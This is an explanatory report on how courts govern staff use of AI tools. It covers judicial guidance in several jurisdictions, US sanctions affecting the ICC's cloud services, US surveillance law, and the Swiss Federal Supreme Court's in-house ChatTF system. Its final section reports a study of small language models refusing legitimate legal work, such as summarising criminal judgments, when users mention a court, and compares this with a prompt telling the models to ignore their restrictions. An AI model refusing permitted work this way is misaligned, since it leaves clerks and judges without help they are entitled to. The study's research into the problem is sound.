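The current rules for judges in England and Wales are in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (8 October 2025). Judges and their staff must treat anything they type into a public chatbot as "published to all the world", and may enter only information already in the public domain. Stricter conditions published in October 2026 now bar English judges from pasting public court filings into ChatGPT, which the 2025 guidance alone would allow. New York judges may not do this either.

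The guidance states that public chatbots remember every question and can use the text to answer other people. This overstates the danger, much as the tribunal's remark in Munir did. It does little harm as a rule of thumb, but a judge who notices the overstatement may take the rest of the warning less seriously.

The guidance also advises judges to switch off chat history, after which conversations "will be permanently deleted" in 30 days. The April 2025 edition said the same, but a month later the New York preservation order made this unreliable for ChatGPT. OpenAI's duty to keep chats sent from the UK has since ended. The next sentence of the guidance tells judges to assume that what they enter is disclosed even with history off, so the order posed no risk to judges who followed that advice.

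The status of Microsoft Copilot is less clear. In April 2025 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary added a section to its guidance introducing Copilot Chat as a private tool on judges' devices, and told judges that text submitted from their official accounts was secure and would not be made public. The October edition dropped that section and does not mention the judges' Copilot. It also dropped earlier advice that judges use a paid subscription if they had one.

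The judiciary had not withdrawn the tool. In *Courts: Artificial Intelligence*, Sackman (2025), a justice minister, told Parliament in November 2025 that judges had secure versions of Copilot and that its deployment had gone through a data protection impact assessment. But the guidance now has detailed rules for public chatbots, which judges may not use for confidential work, and hardly any for the private tool they are meant to use. The main instruction to judges is to make sure a tool is secure before using it, but few judges can test that.

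The main change of 2026, which partly filled this gap, was the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October to supplement the guidance. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that judges may use only approved tools, which must have UK data residency, enterprise data protection and no web access. Barring web access keeps words from a case file out of web searches. The public version of ChatGPT does not meet these conditions, so judges may not use it for judicial work even with public documents.

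As reported, the residency condition does not specify whether the model must run in Britain or only store its data there.

Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* reports that a steering group, chaired by the lead judge for AI, must assess new products and new uses before they go ahead. AI must not decide the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion.

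Sargeant (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence & justice* that in September 2025 a tax tribunal judge became the first in England and Wales to confirm in a reported decision that he had used Copilot, to summarise the parties' documents. She also describes judges who use AI to check anonymised judgments for "jigsaw identification", where a reader could work out who someone is by combining details. When a judge uses this check to protect a child's identity, the judge has to give the model the details that could identify the child.

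### Summarising a sealed family file

Suppose a judge has a 300-page file in a case about where two children should live. It contains the parents' statements, a psychologist's report on one child and a police record about the father. The court has sealed the file, or the law makes it confidential, as is usual for children's cases in England. The judge asks a clerk for a four-page summary before the hearing.

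| Tool | Kerala | New York | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT | Prohibited, unless the High Court has approved it | Prohibited for this file | Prohibited |
| Copilot Chat in the court's own account | Prohibited, unless the High Court has approved it | Allowed after training, if the supervisor agrees | Allowed in principle, if approved for this use |
| An open-weight model on the clerk's own laptop | Prohibited until approved | Prohibited until approved | Prohibited until approved |
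| Checks on the summary | A person verifies it and the court logs the use | The user reviews it thoroughly | The judge verifies it and reads the underlying documents |

**In Kerala**, the clerk may use only an approved AI tool, and only for a permitted purpose. A summary can help the judge find her way through the file, but she would be using AI to reach a finding if she copied into her judgment its account of which parent was telling the truth.

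**In New York**, the clerk cannot avoid the rule on filed documents by deleting the names before using ChatGPT, because the rule applies whether or not the document still identifies anyone. Copilot Chat meets the confidentiality requirement, but the policy treats general-purpose AI as unsuitable for legal writing, and any judge or supervisor may forbid the use of an approved product for a particular task. The rules on court records also apply, so a sealing order that names the permitted readers could rule out Copilot.

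**In England**, the guidance lists summarising as a useful task but requires judges to read the underlying documents themselves. A summary can help a judge prepare, but the judge must still read the 300 pages. This makes sending the file to a hosted model less useful without reducing the exposure of its contents.

Microsoft's terms warn against using Copilot in ways that could affect someone's legal status or rights, according to a report by Natalie Byrom, a former adviser to the courts service, described in *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”* (Hilborne, 2026). Family judges still use Copilot. A summary affects the parents' rights only indirectly if the judge checks it against the file, but it could affect them a great deal if it leaves out a report of violence and nobody notices.

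### Rules for records that need more protection

Other rules cover material or tasks that the three policies treat only in general terms. For example, if the police record in the family file comes from the FBI's databases, an American court that handles it must follow the FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy. The policy requires fingerprint-based background checks for people who can access unencrypted records, including a contractor's staff. Cloud storage must be in the United States, its territories, tribal lands or Canada.

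A storage company can avoid many of the background checks if only the court holds the encryption keys. This is harder with a hosted model, which needs unencrypted text. New York's policy does not mention the FBI's rules, so a product's inclusion on its list does not settle whether police records may be entered into that product.

Each Australian court issues its own directions, as the Administrative Review Tribunal's *Australian perspective AI and judging* explains. In the Supreme Court of New South Wales, Practice Note SC Gen 23 applies to lawyers and litigants. Its provisions on restricted material cover information under a suppression or non-publication order, documents produced under subpoena, and other documents that a party had to disclose and may use only in that case.

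Nobody may enter this material into a generative AI program unless the person responsible for the case is satisfied that the material will stay within the platform's controlled environment and that the supplier is bound to keep it confidential. The material must be used only for that case and not to train any model. Like the Colorado order in Morgan's case, the practice note bases permission on the supplier's obligations rather than the product's name. It does not prohibit short-term storage, so an account with 30-day logs might qualify. Under the court's separate, stricter guidelines for judges, they are not to use generative AI to analyse evidence or write their reasons.

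PYMNTS's *New York Courts Set AI Use Rules for Judges and Staff* (2025) reports that at least four states besides New York have similar rules, including California. California's Rule of Court 10.430 lets each court choose between banning AI and adopting its own policy, which must prohibit staff from entering confidential, personal or other nonpublic information into public AI systems. The federal courts' interim guidance from July 2025 permits staff to use and experiment with AI, warns against delegating core judicial functions to it and encourages each court to write local rules. A federal clerk therefore has to consult the local court or the individual judge to find out exactly how AI may be used with a sealed file.

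The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, advises judicial professionals not to give generative AI confidential or sensitive data, but its advice does not bind courts.

The EU's AI Act binds courts in the EU, but it mainly covers how AI affects decisions. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. This category excludes purely ancillary administrative tasks that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments or communication between staff. The duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

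A tool made to summarise evidence for a judge probably counts as high-risk, although the Act exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task. General-purpose products are harder to classify because their category depends on the use the maker intends. A European court that used an ordinary AI office assistant to interpret evidence could arguably change the product's purpose and take on the maker's legal duties. Users of high-risk systems must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, so a court that wants to minimise records of its prompts will need to check what those logs contain.

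### What is known about compliance

None of the three court systems appears to have published figures on how often staff break the rules or use unapproved tools. In a July 2026 review for the Nuffield Foundation, Sargeant found 45 AI tools in use or development in the areas of British justice she covered, but public evaluations of only a few. No pilot or evaluation covers judges' informal use of AI. Human review is the courts' main safeguard, but she found no evaluation of a British deployment that tested whether human review works.

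The best-documented breaches come from the American federal courts. In October 2025 two judges told the chairman of a Senate committee how their staff had used AI in preparing error-filled orders, which the judges had since withdrawn. In New Jersey, an intern for Judge Julien Neals had used ChatGPT for legal research, against a chambers policy that Neals had until then given only orally. In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help draft an order. Wingate said the clerk had entered no sealed or confidential information.

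These cases became known because lawyers noticed mistakes in the published orders. If a clerk pastes a sealed report into a chatbot and gets an accurate summary, there is no such mistake to notice, so breaches of confidentiality in particular are likely to be undercounted.

Kerala's logs could eventually provide better evidence, but a clerk who secretly uses ChatGPT is unlikely to record it. A court can block websites on its own devices and examine its network traffic, but neither measure will detect someone who photographs a page with a private phone. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* notes that it is still uncertain how courts will enforce existing ethical duties where AI is involved.

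### An approved list or a ban on cloud tools

An approved list gives staff tools they are allowed to use, which courts with large backlogs have good reason to want. The Leaflet's *What is the Kerala HC’s new AI policy all about?* reports that India has more than 50 million pending cases and argues that Kerala's rules need investment in infrastructure and training alongside them. If a court offers no useful tool, some staff will probably use their personal accounts, which have the worst terms, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

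British ministers make a related argument about fairness. *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* (Rose, 2026) reports Sackman's view that City law firms should not work at the cutting edge while the courts are "stuck in the analogue age". Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026) reports that the government had already announced new AI tools for judges in June. A ban on cloud tools would leave judges to read unaided the long submissions that lawyers increasingly produce with AI.

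However, a product can change after a court adds it to an approved list. For example, an entry that read only "Claude on Amazon Bedrock" would have covered the terms both before and after Anthropic's retention rule of June 2026. New York tells staff to check its list regularly, but the list shows products and hosting arrangements, not how long each supplier keeps text or who may read it.

Byrom also argues that the British government has moved from publicly built and owned court technology to private suppliers through "delegation by default", because of tight budgets and the disappointing results of a £1 billion reform programme. A court that depends on Microsoft for its everyday tools has little bargaining power if the terms get worse.

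A ban on cloud tools avoids that dependence and is easier to apply. Staff don't need to understand retention settings, and the court doesn't need to trust promises it cannot check. No outside provider holds a copy that another court could order it to keep or disclose. But the court must either do without large language models or run one itself, as the Swiss Federal Supreme Court does, and a small district court could hardly run one alone. A ban also excludes services under negotiated contracts with strict limits, even though these are less dangerous than consumer chatbots.

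A court can combine the two approaches if its list states which documents each tool may receive. It could then allow Copilot for correspondence and ordinary filings, and keep sealed children's cases on its own computers. New York comes closest to this, but its rules have only two classes of tool and put a child's psychological report in the same class as a docket number.

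## Foreign government power over a cloud provider: the International Criminal Court and Microsoft

A cloud provider has to obey the government of its own country, even if a court using its tool has approved it, checked its retention settings and chosen a nearby data centre. Jurisdictional reach is a government's legal power to compel or restrict a provider, wherever its data centres are. The United States, where most of the leading model providers are based, can use this power to make a company stop serving a customer or hand over the customer's data.

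The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, has lost service. The case involves email and office software, not a language model, but a court that uses a model hosted by an American company depends on that company in the same way.

### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 President Trump signed an order imposing sanctions over what he called the International Criminal Court's "illegitimate and baseless actions" against the United States and Israel, according to the US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC, 2025). The court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. The sanctions applied to the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan.

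By May, Khan had lost access to his email and bank accounts, according to an Associated Press report in PBS's *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (2025). He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. *Life under sanctions* describes how heavily the court relied on American IT companies for its daily work.

Microsoft's explanations have changed. Its president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended services to the court. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* also quotes a spokesperson who mentioned a process that led to "excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services" but did not say who excluded him. Hugh Milward, a senior Microsoft executive, later told a British parliamentary committee that the court, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off the email. Microsoft then asked Parliament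 to correct that evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Dutch newspapers reported that Microsoft had said the sanctions required Khan's access to be closed, according to Bhyllabus l'énigme's blog post *Dari Kotak Surel Jaksa ICC ke Desktop NixOS* (2026).

Nobody seriously disputes that Khan lost his account because of the sanctions, and there is no evidence that Microsoft cut off the rest of the court at that time. It remains unclear who closed the account and whether the court had a real choice. The competing versions may both be partly true, since the court's administrators could have closed the account after Microsoft told them that the sanctions left no alternative.

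### The court's position in late 2026

In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, as Digital Watch's *ICC to replace Microsoft Office with European open-source platform* reported. The German state wholly owns openDesk's supplier, ZenDiS, according to Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office ‘to remain autonomous’* (2025).

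By September 2026 the court had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The court's deputy prosecutor told the newspaper that it was building a "buffer" against sanctions, and the court had also paid staff months in advance. A day earlier, Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) had reported that Microsoft ended the relationship. Nieuws.nl's account that the court left is more convincing, because the court had announced the move a year earlier and one of its officials described the preparations.

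Choosing European suppliers did not remove the risk. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had given up its contracts with the court for fear of American sanctions. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had threatened in July to sanction organisations that work with the court, according to *UK watchdog upholds ICC prosecutor Khan's suspension* (Quell, 2026). A company with no American parent may still need dollars, American customers or American software, and sanctions can cut off its access to all three.

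On 9 October 2026 the United States put the court itself on its sanctions list. *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026) reported that the sanctions cut the court off from American technology companies and gave American businesses six months to end their dealings with it.

OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) lists four exemptions to the sanctions, issued the same day as the designation, including one for "Telecommunications and Enterprise Software". Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of a Dutch newspaper report, describes this exemption as a licence for American companies to supply, develop and maintain enterprise software for the court, with no end date. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) distinguishes the exemption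 for IT services from a 180-day licence for activities needed to keep the court running, which would expire in early April 2027.

The November report in Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026) that the sanctions block Microsoft's services to the court therefore seems too broad. American companies are still allowed to supply some software, but they don't have to, and OFAC can withdraw a general licence at any time. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the court's judges are suing to overturn the sanctions on them and the order behind those sanctions.

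The European Union could respond with its blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions. This might stop a supplier like ProcoliX from leaving, but it would force the supplier to choose between breaking European law and risking American penalties. The Dutch foreign minister has called the statute the "nuclear option".

### Why the dependence is the same for a hosted model

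If the ICC had used an American company's hosted model to search witness statements, the provider would have needed a licence to continue once the court was on the sanctions list. It is unclear from the title of the software licence whether a model reached through an API counts as enterprise software, and a cautious provider might suspend the account while its lawyers worked that out.

A model is harder to replace than email in one way. Khan could switch to Proton Mail because email works the same way everywhere, but nobody can move a closed model to another supplier unless its maker cooperates. Another model may answer the same prompts differently, so the court would have to test it before relying on it.

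In another way, the court has less to lose if it is cut off from a language model than from a mailbox. A mailbox may contain years of correspondence, but a model that receives each document with the request need not hold anything the court lacks. The court loses this advantage if it keeps its only copies of search indexes or annotated chronologies in the provider's account.

Law firms could face a similar problem through their clients. The 2025 order prohibits Americans from providing services for the benefit of a sanctioned person unless an exemption applies. A London firm that represents a sanctioned judge would therefore need advice on whether its American model provider may process the judge's case, even though the firm is not sanctioned.

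### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive that interrupted access to two of its language models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's account in CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

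Anthropic disabled the models for all customers to make sure it complied, although the directive did not order a general shutdown. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days later.

The nationality rule would have been difficult to apply quickly. Blocking requests from abroad would not have been enough, because the rule also covered a French lawyer in a New York office. A firm usually reaches a model through a shared account or another company's software, which may not identify the user to the provider. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to assess whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality.

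The withdrawal probably did little damage to legal work, because the models had been available for only three days and few firms could have relied on them yet. The same interruption would be more serious if a firm had used the model for a year. A defendant in a US federal civil case normally has 21 days to answer a complaint, so a 19-day interruption would cover most of that period. A firm halfway through a large document review would have to switch models and check whether the new one sorted documents by the same standard, or finish the work by hand.

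Rules such as Kerala's approval requirement or the notice clause in Jeffries can also delay switching. A court or firm's backup model should come from a different provider. If the danger is sanctions on the court itself, a second American provider doesn't help.

A later directive could affect users more unequally if providers learn to check nationality, because they could then keep serving Americans and block everyone else. An American company's lawyers might still have access to a model that their opponents in London and the English judge could no longer use.

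### How the CLOUD Act works

Sanctions and export controls can cut off a service, whereas the CLOUD Act of 2018 mainly concerns access to data. Congress passed the act while Microsoft was contesting in court an American warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. The act made clear that such warrants can cover data stored abroad.

The CLOUD Act applies to orders under an older law, the Stored Communications Act. It did not allow American officials to search foreign data centres at will. For example, suppose a prosecutor in New York is investigating a German executive for fraud and wants his prompts, which an American model provider stores in Frankfurt. To rely on the CLOUD Act, the prosecutor would need an order under the Stored Communications Act.

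1. **Who can receive the order?** The law covers companies that provide communications services, or computer storage or processing, to the public. A hosted model probably falls within the second description. The company must be subject to American jurisdiction, which can include a European company with enough business in the United States.
2. **Which data can it cover?** The provider must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", in whatever country it is stored. The act does not require a provider to be able to decrypt data.
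3. **What must the prosecutor show?** To get the text of the prompts, the prosecutor would normally need a warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause to believe that they contain evidence of a crime. A subpoena or a lesser court order is enough for some account records, such as names and payment details.
4. **Who finds out?** The government does not have to notify the customer when it uses a warrant, and a judge can temporarily forbid the provider to do so.
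5. **How can the provider object?** The act lets it ask a court to cancel or change the order if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and that disclosure could break the law of a country with a CLOUD Act agreement. Britain and Australia have such agreements. For data protected by German law, the provider would have to rely on the older doctrine of comity, under which a judge weighs the interests of both countries.

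The executive can hardly object to an order he does not know about. This matters for privileged text because the provider may not know that a prompt contains a lawyer's advice. In 2017 the US Justice Department advised prosecutors to seek a business's data from the business itself where practical, which would give a law firm the chance to claim privilege. However, this is only a policy, so the firm cannot enforce it.

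European law can conflict with the order. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The GDPR's other grounds for transfer remain available. A provider may therefore have to risk breaking either European law or the law of the country that issued the order.

Zero data retention (ZDR) helps here for the same reason it helped against the order to preserve OpenAI users' chats. A judge issued that order under ordinary powers over a party to a civil case, not under the CLOUD Act, which an opponent in a civil lawsuit cannot use.

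### How Section 702 differs

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows American intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the compelled help of service providers. Discussions of cloud services often treat it and the CLOUD Act as one risk, but they work differently:

| | CLOUD Act | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Evidence in a criminal investigation | Foreign intelligence |
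| Possible targets | Anyone, including Americans | Foreigners reasonably believed to be outside the United States |
| Approval | A judge approves each warrant for content | A special court approves the programme's rules, and agencies choose individual targets |
| Data | Data the provider already holds | Stored and future communications |
| Objection by the provider | In an ordinary federal court | In the special court, largely in secret |
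| Notice to the customer | Sometimes, often after a delay | Almost never |

A law firm can estimate its exposure to a criminal warrant because it knows whether American prosecutors might be interested in its client. Its exposure to surveillance under Section 702 is harder to estimate. "Foreign intelligence" includes some information about the conduct of American foreign affairs, so an ICC file on the actions of American soldiers is an obvious candidate for surveillance, unlike an English employee's dismissal claim.

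ZDR also offers less certainty against Section 702. The provider still handles the text while the model processes it, and an order that covers future communications does not depend on stored logs. There is no public evidence that the agencies have used Section 702 to collect language model prompts in this way, but such evidence would be unlikely to appear because the programme operates in secret.

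### Whether a public body may accept this risk

Switzerland's data protection commissioners concluded in a November 2025 resolution that, in most cases, public bodies should not use large international providers' online software for particularly sensitive personal data or data under a statutory duty of secrecy. They allowed an exception if the public body encrypts the data itself and the provider has no access to the key. They were concerned about the CLOUD Act, limited transparency, long chains of subcontractors and providers' power to change their terms unilaterally.

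Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate in June 2025 supports part of this view. A senator asked Anton Carniaux, the legal affairs director of Microsoft France, to guarantee under oath that the company would never, without France's agreement, give the American government French citizens' data that public bodies had entrusted to it. He said he could not guarantee this, but that it had never happened.

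In April 2026, lawyers at the Swiss firm Bär & Karrer responded to the strict view by arguing that the American powers are narrow and that no option is free of risk. Much of the law supports them. An American prosecutor needs a specific case and, to obtain content, normally a judge's approval. Swiss authorities can also order companies to produce evidence and can pass it to the United States under a treaty. A court that moves its files to its own server to avoid an unlikely American warrant may increase the risk of theft if it maintains the server poorly.

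European-owned providers can also be subject to foreign orders. In 2024, Canadian police obtained an order requiring the French company OVHcloud to produce data from servers outside Canada, and an Ontario judge refused to cancel it the following year.

Bär & Karrer and the commissioners are partly answering different questions. Bär & Karrer considers how likely and how serious disclosure is, which is a sensible way to compare suppliers. The commissioners asked whether a public body may give up control of information that citizens had to provide. A mother in a custody case cannot choose a court that uses a different cloud provider, so a low probability of disclosure may not be enough to justify the court's choice in her case.

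The strict view is weaker where it relies mainly on the CLOUD Act, because an American warrant is very unlikely for most family or employment files. Its argument about loss of control is stronger and is supported by events in 2026, when Anthropic imposed a retention rule on its strongest models and then, within the same month, withdrew them under a government order. A public body could reasonably accept the risk of a warrant for ordinary files and still refuse to rely for its daily work on a service that can suddenly become unavailable.

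### The Data Privacy Framework and the Latombe case

The EU-US Data Privacy Framework determines only whether a company may send personal data from the EU to the United States. In July 2023 the European Commission decided that American companies that join the framework protect the data adequately. A European law firm can therefore send the colleague's data to a participating model provider without separate transfer safeguards, though it still needs the processor contract that Article 28 requires.

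The EU's Court of Justice struck down the framework's two predecessors, Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, largely because of American surveillance. The United States responded with new limits on intelligence collection and a Data Protection Review Court, to which Europeans can bring complaints through their national regulator.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. He argued that the new review court was not independent of the American government, and that agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court rejected his case in September 2025. It found that the review court's members had enough safeguards, including limits on their dismissal, and that review after bulk collection was sufficient. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice the following month.

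The General Court assessed the framework as it stood in July 2023. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog with a role in the framework, which left the board without a quorum. The ruling therefore does not settle whether the safeguards still work as the Commission described them.

If the framework were no longer valid, firms could use standard contractual clauses, which are model terms approved by the Commission, but they would then have to assess the effect of American surveillance law themselves. The framework and the clauses cover only data transfers, so neither prevents a CLOUD Act order or requires a provider to keep serving a customer.

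### What customer-held keys and sovereign clouds can do

If only the customer has the key to a stored file, an American provider that receives a warrant can hand over only unreadable data. An ordinary hosted model needs readable text, so the Swiss commissioners' exception works for an encrypted archive but not for a request to summarise a document in it.

Customer-controlled keys still limit the data a government can obtain through an order. If a court withdraws the provider's access to a key after a case ends, the provider can no longer read the stored copies. The keys don't keep the service running, however, so a court that loses its account also loses access to the model, even if it holds its own keys.

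Companies call several different arrangements "sovereign". Microsoft promised in April 2025 to contest any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. Those measures might help if all European customers were threatened, but Khan's case concerned one sanctioned individual, while others at the court kept their service. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, has separate European companies and staff, but Amazon still owns it. In France, S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls, runs Google's cloud technology itself.

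| Arrangement | Could an American order stop the service? | Could an American order reach readable text? |
|---|---|---|
| American provider, data stored in Europe | Yes | Yes, if the provider holds it |
| Separate European company with an American owner | Possibly, through the owner | Possibly, if the owner controls the data |
| European operator using American software | It could stop updates and support | Less likely, depending on who has access |
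| European provider running an open-weight model | Not directly, but fear of sanctions could | Only if the provider is subject to American jurisdiction |

The model and the cloud provider need separate checks. If a European operator offers a closed American model, an export order against the model's maker could still make the model unavailable. An open-weight model avoids this particular risk because its maker cannot take back a copy the operator has already downloaded.

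Public bodies in Europe have started to prepare alternatives to their office software. In the Netherlands, eight municipalities are testing DAWO, a digital workplace that the government is building on a version of Linux, according to Bhyllabus l'énigme. As a smaller first precaution, a court that uses a hosted model can keep its prompts, indexes and finished work in ordinary formats on its own systems. If it lost access to the model, it could send the same material to another one the next day.

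## A court that runs its own model: the Swiss Federal Supreme Court

A provider cannot switch off a model that a court has downloaded and runs on its own computers. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court introduced such a system in 2025. The system, called ChatTF after the court's French name, Tribunal fédéral, gives judges and clerks an internal alternative to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

According to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2026), the court hears 7,000 to 8,000 appeals a year and employs 40 judges and over 170 clerks. In 2024 it spent almost CHF 115 million, of which just under 7% went on IT (about CHF 8 million, or roughly CHF 1,000 per appeal). This pays for a complete IT environment that the court develops and operates itself, so it could add ChatTF to an IT department it already had.

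### Checking anonymised judgments

The court's work with AI began with removing parties' names from the judgments it publishes. Since 2013, staff have had a program that suggests what to remove. It follows fixed rules and searches for the party names recorded in the case management system, including variants such as initials. Daniel Brunner, the court's head of IT, points out in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Gerichtsbarkeit* (2025) that the rules may miss people who are not parties, such as witnesses and doctors.

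To find such names, the court trained a model on the original and anonymised versions of 115,000 decisions. Since 2021 it has used AI as a quality check that adds suggestions to those of the older program. The training data contained the names the court wanted to protect, so it ruled out renting computing power from companies such as Google and Amazon. Instead, it bought two GPUs, the processor cards on which most AI models run.

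The court later got better results from Legal Swiss RoBERTa, a small language model specialised in Swiss legal text. It found 92.26% of the details that needed removing (recall), up from 83.76% with the earlier model, and 92.57% of its suggestions were correct (precision), up from 90.72%. At those rates, the earlier model would miss about 162 of every 1,000 details and the newer one about 77. The older program or a member of staff may catch some of these, but the model misses too many to do the job alone. Even when every name has been removed, a reader may be able to identify someone from the facts of a case.

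### Green chats and grey chats

ChatTF handles a much wider range of text, and some of it can leave the court. In chats that the software marks in green, an open-weight model answers on the court's own equipment and the text stays there. In chats marked in grey, the prompt goes to a commercial model outside the court.

In April 2025 the green models were Meta's Llama 3.3 and Microsoft's Phi 3, and the grey ones were ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. *Open Source AI @ Swiss Federal Supreme Court* (Brunner, 2026) lists the internal models as Llama 3.3 and Apertus, an open model from Swiss universities. ChatGPT and Gemini remain available as outside models.

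Before a grey prompt leaves the court, ChatTF replaces sensitive details, then restores them in the answer. Because the court can reverse the replacement, this is pseudonymisation, though the court calls it anonymisation. A stricter rule also bars staff from entering personal data, internal or confidential information, or anything protected by contract into a commercial model. The rule is a sensible backup, since even the court's specialised model for judgments misses about 8% of the details it should find.

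A clerk might need a German translation of a French witness statement in a rape case. She can paste the whole statement, names included, into a green chat, and a model provider served with an American warrant would have no copy to hand over. If she picks a grey chat by mistake, the statement leaves the court, including any details the software fails to replace. The court could prevent that mistake by blocking grey chats for staff who work on criminal cases, but those staff would then lose the stronger models for harmless work too.

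*Künstliche Intelligenz am Bundesgericht* (Brunner, 2025) lists the court's other rules. Staff may use ChatTF only for work and should prefer the open models. They must check answers for accuracy and completeness, compare them with other sources, and take responsibility for what they use. By 2026 Brunner had added that nobody gets access without training, and his slides on lessons learned include the words "No Drafting!". A member of the court always makes the decision.

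That leaves translation, summaries, spelling, rephrasing and dictation, including dictation from Swiss German into another language. The court also has a search engine that finds earlier cases by meaning, and Brunner recommends a search engine over a language model for finding specific information. He treats a summary that gives a judge an idea of a case differently from one the court will publish, because a mistake in a published summary can damage public trust.

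### What the auditors wanted to know

The audit office published its examination of ChatTF and the anonymisation software in May 2026. It mainly examined whether AI made the court more efficient, but also whether the court's use of AI was trustworthy and whether other federal courts could share the work.

The audit office (EFK in German) said in its annual report for 2025 that it deliberately concentrates on the opportunities AI offers and does not want to stifle good ideas because of possible risks. However, it said it expects institutions to set goals and measure whether they reach them.

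Efficiency is hard to measure at a court like this one. ChatTF prompts users to click a thumbs-up when an answer is correct, so that the court can later use their expertise to specialise its AI. The votes may show which tasks the model does well, but not how long a clerk spent checking the answer. To find out whether ChatTF saves time, the court would have to compare how long similar tasks take with and without it, including the time spent checking answers.

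### When a small model refuses to read a criminal case

A model running on the court's own computers can still refuse requests. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, studied over-refusal, in which a model turns down a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Criminal files can trigger this, just as they can trigger a provider's safety filters.

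The researchers tested Llama 3.1, Gemma 4, Qwen 3 and Apertus in versions with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. All four ran on a single gaming graphics card. In the first experiment, each model received 1,000 harmless questions that sound dangerous, 200 from each of five categories such as violence and illegal acts. The researchers asked the questions on their own, then again with an introductory sentence such as "I am legal counsel working for a national supreme court". They adapted that sentence from prompts used at a supreme court they do not name.

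The introduction made most of the models refuse more often. In English, refusals rose from 7.3% to 13.2% for Llama, from 10.7% to 21.8% for Gemma and from 5.6% to 12.2% for Apertus. Qwen hardly refused anything. Introducing the user as a defence lawyer had a similar effect. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after the polite mention of a supreme court than after a sentence that told them to ignore their content restrictions.

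The second experiment used 200 criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The researchers split the facts sections of these judgments into 1,652 paragraphs and asked the models to extract the key information. The table gives the share of paragraphs that each model refused, without and with the supreme court sentence.

| Model | German | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6% → 28.5% | 12.5% → 23.4% | 18.8% → 69.0% |
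| Apertus 8B | 0.8% → 2.5% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 1.4% → 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.1% → 0.1% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.5% → 0.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.2% → 0.2% |

The facts in these judgments average about eight paragraphs. At a refusal rate of 19.3%, Apertus would refuse to help a French-speaking clerk with one or two of them if she explained where she worked. A German-speaking colleague with the same file would rarely notice a problem. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) warned in an earlier version of the study, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*, that such differences could affect how quickly courts process different kinds of cases.

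The paper's summary puts the increase in refusals at 2 to 20 times, which makes the effect sound more uniform than it is. Across all the English questions in the first experiment, the legal introductions multiplied refusals by between 1.2 and 2.6, depending on the model. The most striking figure for real judgments, Llama's 69%, is for English, but the Swiss court does not write its judgments in English. On the same judgments, Gemma and Qwen almost never refused, with or without the introduction.

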